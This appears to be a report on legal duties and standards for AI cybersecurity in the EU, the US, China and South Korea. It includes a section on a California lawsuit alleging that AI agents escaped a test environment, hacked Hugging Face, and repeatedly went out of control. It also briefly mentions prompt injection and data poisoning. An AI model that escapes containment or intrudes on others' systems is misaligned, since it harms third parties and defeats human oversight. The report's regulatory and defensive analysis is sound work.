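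An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is more useful under NIS2 than under the AI Act because NIS2, like ISO/IEC 27001, is about how an organisation manages security, and it refers to relevant international standards. The certificate doesn't automatically prove compliance, since national rules may require more and the certificate's scope may leave out a system involved in an incident.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets similar but more detailed duties for financial firms and generally takes priority over NIS2 for them. A bank that rents a language model must keep a register of its technology contracts. Those contracts must include certain terms, such as help during incidents and, for important functions, rights to audit the supplier. Some suppliers resist such audits, so the bank should settle audit rights before building on the model.

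### From a technical practice to a presumption of conformity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, so a provider can't be sure how much is enough. A harmonised standard can reduce this uncertainty, though using one is voluntary.

1. The Commission requests a standard. It asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and updated the request in June 2025. They missed the deadlines of April and August 2025.
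2. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standard. Its working group 5 is responsible for cybersecurity.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote during an enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies describe an exceptional measure that skips the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and leaves comments for the next version.
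4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption exists only from this point, and only for the legal requirements that the standard covers.
6. The provider applies the standard, records the evidence in its technical documentation, completes the conformity assessment and signs an EU declaration of conformity.

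The provider of a CV screener does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body checks the evidence before the product goes on sale. If the provider followed a harmonised standard, the system is presumed to conform. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that investigates later then has to prove that it doesn't. Without a harmonised standard, the provider has to argue that its own choice of controls was appropriate.

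For some regulated products, a manufacturer can also avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product has this option only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's "common specifications" covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a cybersecurity standard alone would not be enough.

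Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, lists one standard for the AI Act as published, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, and those on risk management, logging and human oversight as still in development. A supplier that cites EN 18286 should also show its reference in the Official Journal, because publication by CEN and CENELEC doesn't create the presumption of conformity.

The faster procedure may help providers prepare, but it gives national bodies less chance to correct a weak draft before companies start using it. People outside the committees also have trouble following the work. In a notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards.

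### The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity

The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support Article 15(5). It went to enquiry in May 2026, and DIN took comments in Germany until 15 July. In June, the CEN-CENELEC catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. That would leave almost 11 months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, but the Commission would still have to assess and cite the standard in that time.

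Under the draft, a provider would identify its AI-specific assets, vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks are relevant, choose measures, test them and document the results. The draft groups measures for each main type of attack under the five verbs of Article 15: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. An informative annex links the draft's clauses to the legal text. The table shows where some of the practices in earlier sections would probably fit.

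| Practice | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Screen and hash training data | 10.1, data poisoning; 11.4, poisoning resistance testing |
| Verify a downloaded base model | 10.2, model poisoning |
| Limit queries to slow extraction | 10.4, confidentiality attacks; 11.6, confidentiality testing |
| Test for prompt injection | 10.6, generative AI; 11.8, red-team testing |
| Set a release threshold | 11.9, acceptance criteria |
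| Separate the training network | None |

The last row is empty because the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that AI systems also depend on secure infrastructure and leave that to other standards. Article 15 doesn't separate the two, so a provider that follows only prEN 18282 would probably have a presumption of conformity for just part of its duty. It would still need something like the SP 800-53 moderate baseline for its servers and accounts, and would have to justify that choice itself.

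The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative models takes up only about a page, compared with roughly two for data poisoning. Providers can replace techniques that are not "reasonably attainable" with others if they justify this in the technical documentation. Some flexibility makes sense because no known defence reliably stops prompt injection. But it also means that two products could follow the same standard and differ greatly in how well they resist an attack, so a buyer should ask for the justifications as well as the declaration of conformity.

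A supplier can use the draft now to find gaps, but can't claim conformity with a European standard. According to the draft's cover, the text may change without notice.

### Using the Cyber Resilience Act for Article 15

A provider whose product falls under both Acts has another route. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act allows a high-risk AI system to count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

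- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements on secure design.
- The manufacturer's processes meet its requirements on handling vulnerabilities.
- The EU declaration of conformity under that Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The 2026 amendments added a matching rule to the AI Act, Article 42(3), to make this route easier to find, but they did not change how the route works.

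Suppose a company sells its CV screener as software that employers install on their own servers. The company assesses the risks, closes known vulnerabilities, provides updates and prepares an SBOM. If its risk assessment never considers poisoned training data or instructions hidden in CVs, it will probably fail the third condition, even if it did everything else well. If it adds those threats, tests the defences and covers the results in the declaration, it can use the same evidence for both Acts.

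This route doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the company has to show separately that the screener ranks applicants acceptably. It also doesn't help a provider that offers the screener only as an online service that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover. For other providers, the timing is convenient because the two sets of requirements begin to apply on 2 and 11 December 2027.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are a little further ahead. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces a standard on general cybersecurity principles, published on 18 November 2026, with over 30 others in preparation. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI, the third European standards body, had begun the approval process for 17 standards of its own in August. A general standard is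 unlikely to cover data poisoning in much detail, so the provider of an AI product will need to add AI-specific evidence whichever of these standards it uses.

### Why an ISO/IEC certificate gives no presumption

A certificate against ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited either in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act. CEN and CENELEC have adopted the first as EN ISO/IEC 27001, but a certificate against that version gives no presumption either.

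International standards and the AI Act also differ in purpose. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights through requirements on each system. The brief presents its authors' own views, but its analysis closely follows the law and the Commission's request for standards.

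Suppose an attacker can make a CV screener push qualified applicants to the bottom of its list. The employer may lose very little, since it still fills the job. A company could therefore rate the risk as low under ISO/IEC 27001, accept it and keep its certificate. But the rejected applicants lose the chance of a job, and Article 15 requires the provider to consider that harm when choosing security measures, even if the provider itself loses nothing.

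The organisational focus also causes a problem because one management system can cover 20 products, and its auditors may sample only a few of them. An authority investigating the CV screener needs evidence about that product, including the version on sale and the attacks the provider tested.

ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the AI Act because it requires organisations to consider effects on individuals and society, but the JRC finds that the standard's objectives and approach don't align with the Act. Guidance documents can't give a presumption of conformity because they set no requirements. This rules out ISO/IEC 27090, although its list of threats is useful.

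Those who favour ISO standards can reply that Europe should adapt them instead of writing its own. A company selling in several regions could then use the same procedures, evidence and perhaps audits in each. The AI Act also directs participants in standardisation to take account of international standards that are consistent with EU values and rights. Europe has already adapted ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices, which became a harmonised standard after European standards bodies added annexes linking it to EU law.

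ISO 13485 shows that an ISO management standard can support product law. But it was written for makers of medical devices and closely tied to their regulatory duties, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 suits any organisation and lets it set its own criteria for acceptable risk. An annex linking its clauses to Article 15 would not be enough without new requirements on harm to people and on testing each product. A company's existing certificate would then no longer be sufficient.

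The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Starting afresh may have made the standards fit the law better, but the missed deadlines suggest that it also slowed the work.

Reusing individual controls is easier to defend than adopting a whole standard. The JRC accepts that ISO/IEC 27000 controls may suit the infrastructure under an AI system, and that new standards could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Similarly, an informative annex in the draft standard prEN 18282 recommends that organisations include AI in their information security management system. A certified company can therefore keep its access reviews, supplier checks and incident records as evidence for Article 15, but it has to add an assessment of harm to people and test results for the product itself.

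### ETSI's standard and the UK code

ETSI has a finished standard for AI security, EN 304 223, which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. It began as the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. The government took the code to ETSI, which issued a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, that spring. ETSI then turned the specification into a European Standard, dated December 2025.

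The standard has 13 principles, arranged in five phases from secure design to the end of a system's life. They cover, for example, threat assessment, supply chains, testing, monitoring and the disposal of data and models. One principle covers documenting data, models and prompts, including the system prompt, which has no separate element in the G7's list for bills of materials. Each provision is either a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"), and a crosswalk has to record which kind it cites, as with the R and C items in SP 800-218A.

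The "EN" in EN 304 223 means that the European standards system has approved the document. The Commission hasn't cited it as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15. A supplier that claims to be "compliant with the European AI security standard" may be describing EN 304 223 accurately, but a buyer could easily take the claim to mean that the supplier has met the Act's requirements.

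EN 304 223 may be the more useful of the two European documents for organisations outside the high-risk rules. The email company can use it now, and it covers operation and retirement as well as development. A provider of high-risk systems can also start with it, but should organise its evidence by product and by type of attack so it can move the evidence to prEN 18282 once that is final.

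## Requirements in the United States and other countries

The United States has no general federal law on AI security comparable to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. Congress has made NIST's standards binding on federal agencies, which pass many of them on to suppliers through contracts. Two states require the largest AI developers to publish how they use standards, and several states give companies that follow standards a legal defence. Courts can also use standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

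| Route | Whom it affects | How a standard gains force | What happens to those who fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them | Mandatory federal standards point to SP 800-53 | The system may not get permission to operate |
| FedRAMP | Suppliers of cloud services to agencies | Assessors test the service against SP 800-53 controls | The supplier loses federal sales |
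| Defence contracts | Contractors that hold sensitive defence information | Contract clauses cite SP 800-171 | Lost contracts; triple damages for false claims |
| California and New York laws | Developers of the largest models | Developers must keep to the framework they publish | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Ohio and Texas defences | Businesses that choose to use them | The business proves that it followed a named framework | The business loses the defence |
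| Negligence law | Anyone with a duty of care | Either side can use the standard as evidence | Damages |

### Federal agencies and their suppliers

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information. FIPS 200, a mandatory standard, requires agencies to choose their controls from SP 800-53. Inspectors general evaluate each agency's security programme every year. National security systems follow separate rules.

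FISMA also covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf. If the company whose model answers customers' email did the same work for a federal agency, the agency would set the impact level and the company would have to implement the matching controls. If a company just sells the agency a copy of its software, the agency runs the system and the company only has to meet the terms of its contract.

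Cloud services usually go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Assessors test the service against a set of SP 800-53 controls, and other agencies can reuse the result. FedRAMP's moderate baseline for Revision 5 has 323 controls, somewhat more than NIST's own moderate baseline. The authorisation covers a defined system, so, as with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a buyer should check whether that system includes the stored weights and the training cluster.

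Defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information must follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements derived from SP 800-53. Since November 2025, the Defense Department has been phasing in contract terms that require proof of compliance under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The second of CMMC's three levels covers 110 requirements, and many contractors at that level need an outside assessor.

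A contractor that knowingly overstates its compliance can also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A crosswalk that overstates compliance is therefore much riskier in a federal contract than in a sales brochure. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a defence contractor that had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for SP 800-171. A consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported.

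Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to create a framework of security practices for the AI systems it buys, covering insiders, supply chains, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The department must build on existing material such as NIST's SP 800 series and CMMC, and set stricter protection for the most capable systems. The act provides for adding the framework to contracts through the defence procurement rules. Suppliers whose contracts do not yet include the framework should treat section 1513 as a guide to what the department will ask for.

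### Software attestation from 2021 to 2026

Federal policy on secure software development has changed direction since 2021. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to software that many agencies used. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which led NIST to revise the Secure Software Development Framework. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain statements from suppliers that they followed practices from the framework.

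CISA released a common form for these statements in March 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, the form was meant to standardise how the government evaluated its software supply chain. A senior executive signed it to confirm, for example, that the company separated its build environments and checked for vulnerabilities. Agencies had to collect the forms for critical software from June 2024 and for other covered software from September.

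OMB withdrew the general requirement on 23 January 2026, less than two years after CISA released the form. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argues that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies can now develop their own requirements (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

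Agencies still have to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and have a policy for checking both. They may continue to use the form and may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud platform, Vought tells agencies to ask for a list of what is in the running production system, which avoids the gaps in a list made from source code.

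It is fair to call the form unproven, since a signature is weak evidence of how a company writes software. The form also came out four months before SP 800-218A, so a signed copy doesn't show that a supplier protects its training data or weights. However, the memorandum contains no evidence that tailored requirements work better. A supplier to ten agencies may now get ten different questionnaires, so it should organise its evidence by SSDF task and reuse it.

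### Executive Order 14409 and proposals in Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It deals with the most capable models, and its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to do two things:

- Develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
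- Design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can stay out of the framework without violating the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

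Although the framework is voluntary, the government has other ways to put pressure on developers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Taking part in the framework is poor evidence of compliance with most controls in a security crosswalk. The tests measure what a model could do to other people's systems, while SC-07(10), for example, is about whether someone could copy the model's weights. A developer could complete the full review and still store its weights insecurely.

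Some proposals in Congress would require testing. In July, the Congressional Research Service cited the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. It also cited a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessments and security testing for frontier models. Neither is binding, so a supplier might use them for planning but shouldn't list them as requirements in a crosswalk.

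### State laws on the largest models

California was the first state to pass a law on the safety of frontier models, SB 53. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

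| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A general model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large developer | Develops a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | The same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
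| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services supervises developers and can write rules |

The threshold is ten times the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training Tern-8B, the invented base model, took less than 1% of the computing power needed to reach it. The email company would probably not be covered by either law even if it fine-tuned a much larger model, because a company is a frontier developer only if it uses that much computing power itself. DWT adds that companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model aren't frontier developers.

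Both laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and how it secures unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. Neither law mentions SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001, or sets a minimum level of protection.

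The standards gain legal force through the developer's written commitments. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework or to make a materially false statement about complying with it. Suppose a developer's published framework requires two people to approve every copy of its model weights, and an engineer copies them without that approval. The developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million, even though no standard required it to adopt the rule. If the framework had stated only that the developer "takes account of NIST guidance", a violation would be much harder for the attorney general to prove.

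This gives developers a reason to be vague. New York's wording may limit that a little. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The New York office could use its rule-making power to define how much detail is enough.

The reporting duties in both laws are narrow. Unauthorised access to weights, for example, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury or the event meets another part of the definition. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model and keep it for later use without triggering a report. The EU's code of practice would call for a first report of such a theft within five days. The maximum penalties also differ greatly. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the AI Act's maximum of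 3% is $600 million.

Developers below the $500 million threshold must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model, but the penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers. In New York, large developers must register by 1 January, and on 17 November the attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

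A presidential order from December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT notes that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The order doesn't itself suspend either law, so developers still have reason to prepare for both.

### Laws that reward following a framework

Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act encourages businesses to follow a security framework but doesn't require it. A business sued in tort over a data breach allegedly caused by poor security has a defence if its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171, FedRAMP and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

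The business has to prove its conformity, so the quality of its crosswalk matters. A table of control numbers would be weak evidence compared with dated tests and a record of who approved each exception. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has one year to conform to the new version.

The defence covers breaches of personal or restricted information. It could help the email company if its agent sent customers' records to an attacker, but probably not if the agent issued wrongful refunds. The list doesn't include SP 800-218A or ISO/IEC 42001, so an AI developer that followed only those two couldn't rely on the defence.

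Texas has two relevant laws. The first, in force since September 2025, protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. It doesn't protect them from ordinary damages. The required programme depends on size:

- Businesses with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password policies and staff training.
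- Those with 20 to 99 employees need the basic group of the CIS Controls, a list of safeguards from the non-profit Center for Internet Security.
- Those with 100 to 249 employees need a full framework such as SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001.

The second law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, has applied since January 2026. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. Finding the violation through red teaming can also support a defence. Penalties range from $10,000 for a correctable violation to $200,000 for an uncorrectable one. The NIST profile covers much more than security, so a crosswalk to SP 800-53 wouldn't be enough by itself.

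### Common practice and reasonable care

Most companies in most states have no such statute to rely on. If a customer sues for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. The usual practice of similar companies is evidence of what counts as reasonable, and a widely used standard helps show what that practice is. Wallsten and Oh Lam therefore expect courts to use NIST's agent standards as a benchmark.

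US courts can hold a company liable even if it followed common practice in its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast, but most tug owners didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

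Hand later gave a rough test for deciding when leaving out a precaution is negligent. A company should take the precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the email company's agent can change customers' account details without approval. The company estimates a 2% chance each year that an attacker will exploit this and cause losses of $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Having staff approve the changes would cost $8,000 a year and prevent 80% of the expected loss, or $16,000. Leaving out this check would look careless even if every competitor left it out too. If the check cost $50,000 a year, the company would have a much better argument for leaving it out. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but they weigh the same considerations.

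Following a standard can therefore help a defendant, but it doesn't guarantee a win. A defendant that didn't follow one may still win, because the customer must also show that this failure caused the harm. For example, a missing backup doesn't cause a refund to be sent to a thief.

Either side in a legal dispute can use a crosswalk as evidence. If the crosswalk marks prompt injection as "none" and the company did nothing further, the customer's lawyer can use that row to show that the company knew about the gap. The company can address this by recording what it decided and why. Hiding the gap would look worse once the lawyer tested the crosswalk.

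### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with safeguards deliberately left out or removed;
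- ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped from the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it;
- failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models securely and monitored them;
- lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own admission, and withheld details from investigators.

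No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

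The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that the state has joined a coalition of 15 states also seeking answers from the company about the incident.

The complaint's caption cites two general California statutes, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, rather than SB 53. The general statutes apply to companies of any size and allow a court to order a company to change its practices, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines. A small developer that tells customers it tests agents in a sealed environment could face a deception claim if that environment has an open connection to the internet, regardless of which standards the developer follows.

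OpenAI's point about other labs resembles the tug owners' argument. If every lab has trouble controlling its agents, the problem may be hard, but OpenAI's precautions could still have been inadequate. The comparison is loose because *The T.J. Hooper* was about negligence, while California is suing over nuisance and deception.

### China and South Korea

China regulates AI services more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets numerical pass marks, whereas NIST and ISO/IEC leave these to the organisation. For example, reviewers must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. GB/T 45654, a national standard on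 the same subject, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it when they register.

A fixed pass mark makes assessments easier to compare, but the Chinese standard's assessments mostly concern illegal or harmful content and would do little against data poisoning. A dataset of a million documents could pass with 40,000 unacceptable ones, far more than Souly and colleagues needed for the attacks they tested. A company that meets the standard still needs the data protections described earlier.

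South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, about the same threshold as in California and New York. Developers of those systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor for incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a large developer, an order to correct a problem probably matters more than the fine.

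### Legal duties or voluntary standards

The main argument for legal duties is that they apply even to organisations that would rather not take part. The California and New York legislatures both found that major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Laws can also be enforced. An attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework, whereas NIST can't sue a company that falsely claims to follow SP 800-218A.

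But a legal minimum can be very low. A developer may satisfy that part of SB 53 by accurately describing weak protection for its weights and then doing what it described. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would go further by requiring the state to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that attacks change faster than legislatures can respond. NIST published a draft successor to its attack taxonomy about 20 months after the current edition, without a vote. This advantage is real but easy to overstate, since NIST's AI overlays have been delayed. Government mandates can also change quickly. OMB withdrew the attestation requirement in a two-page memorandum.

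Cost is a stronger argument for small firms. A $40,000 audit would take 2% of revenue at a company with $2 million in sales, but 0.002% at one with $2 billion. A small company that is free to choose can spend the money on the two or three controls that matter most to it. Legislators can reduce the burden with revenue thresholds, as in California, or with tiers, as in Texas. Neither helps if a large customer demands a certificate, so a small supplier's heaviest duties may come from its contracts.

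Law and standards work better together than either does alone. Law is better suited to duties that shouldn't depend on goodwill, such as reporting serious incidents and telling the truth about security, and standards to technical details, such as how to isolate a training cluster. A statute that refers to the latest edition of a standard can stay current, but it lets a standards body change a company's legal position without a legislative vote. Ohio sensibly limits this problem by giving companies one year to catch up with a new edition.
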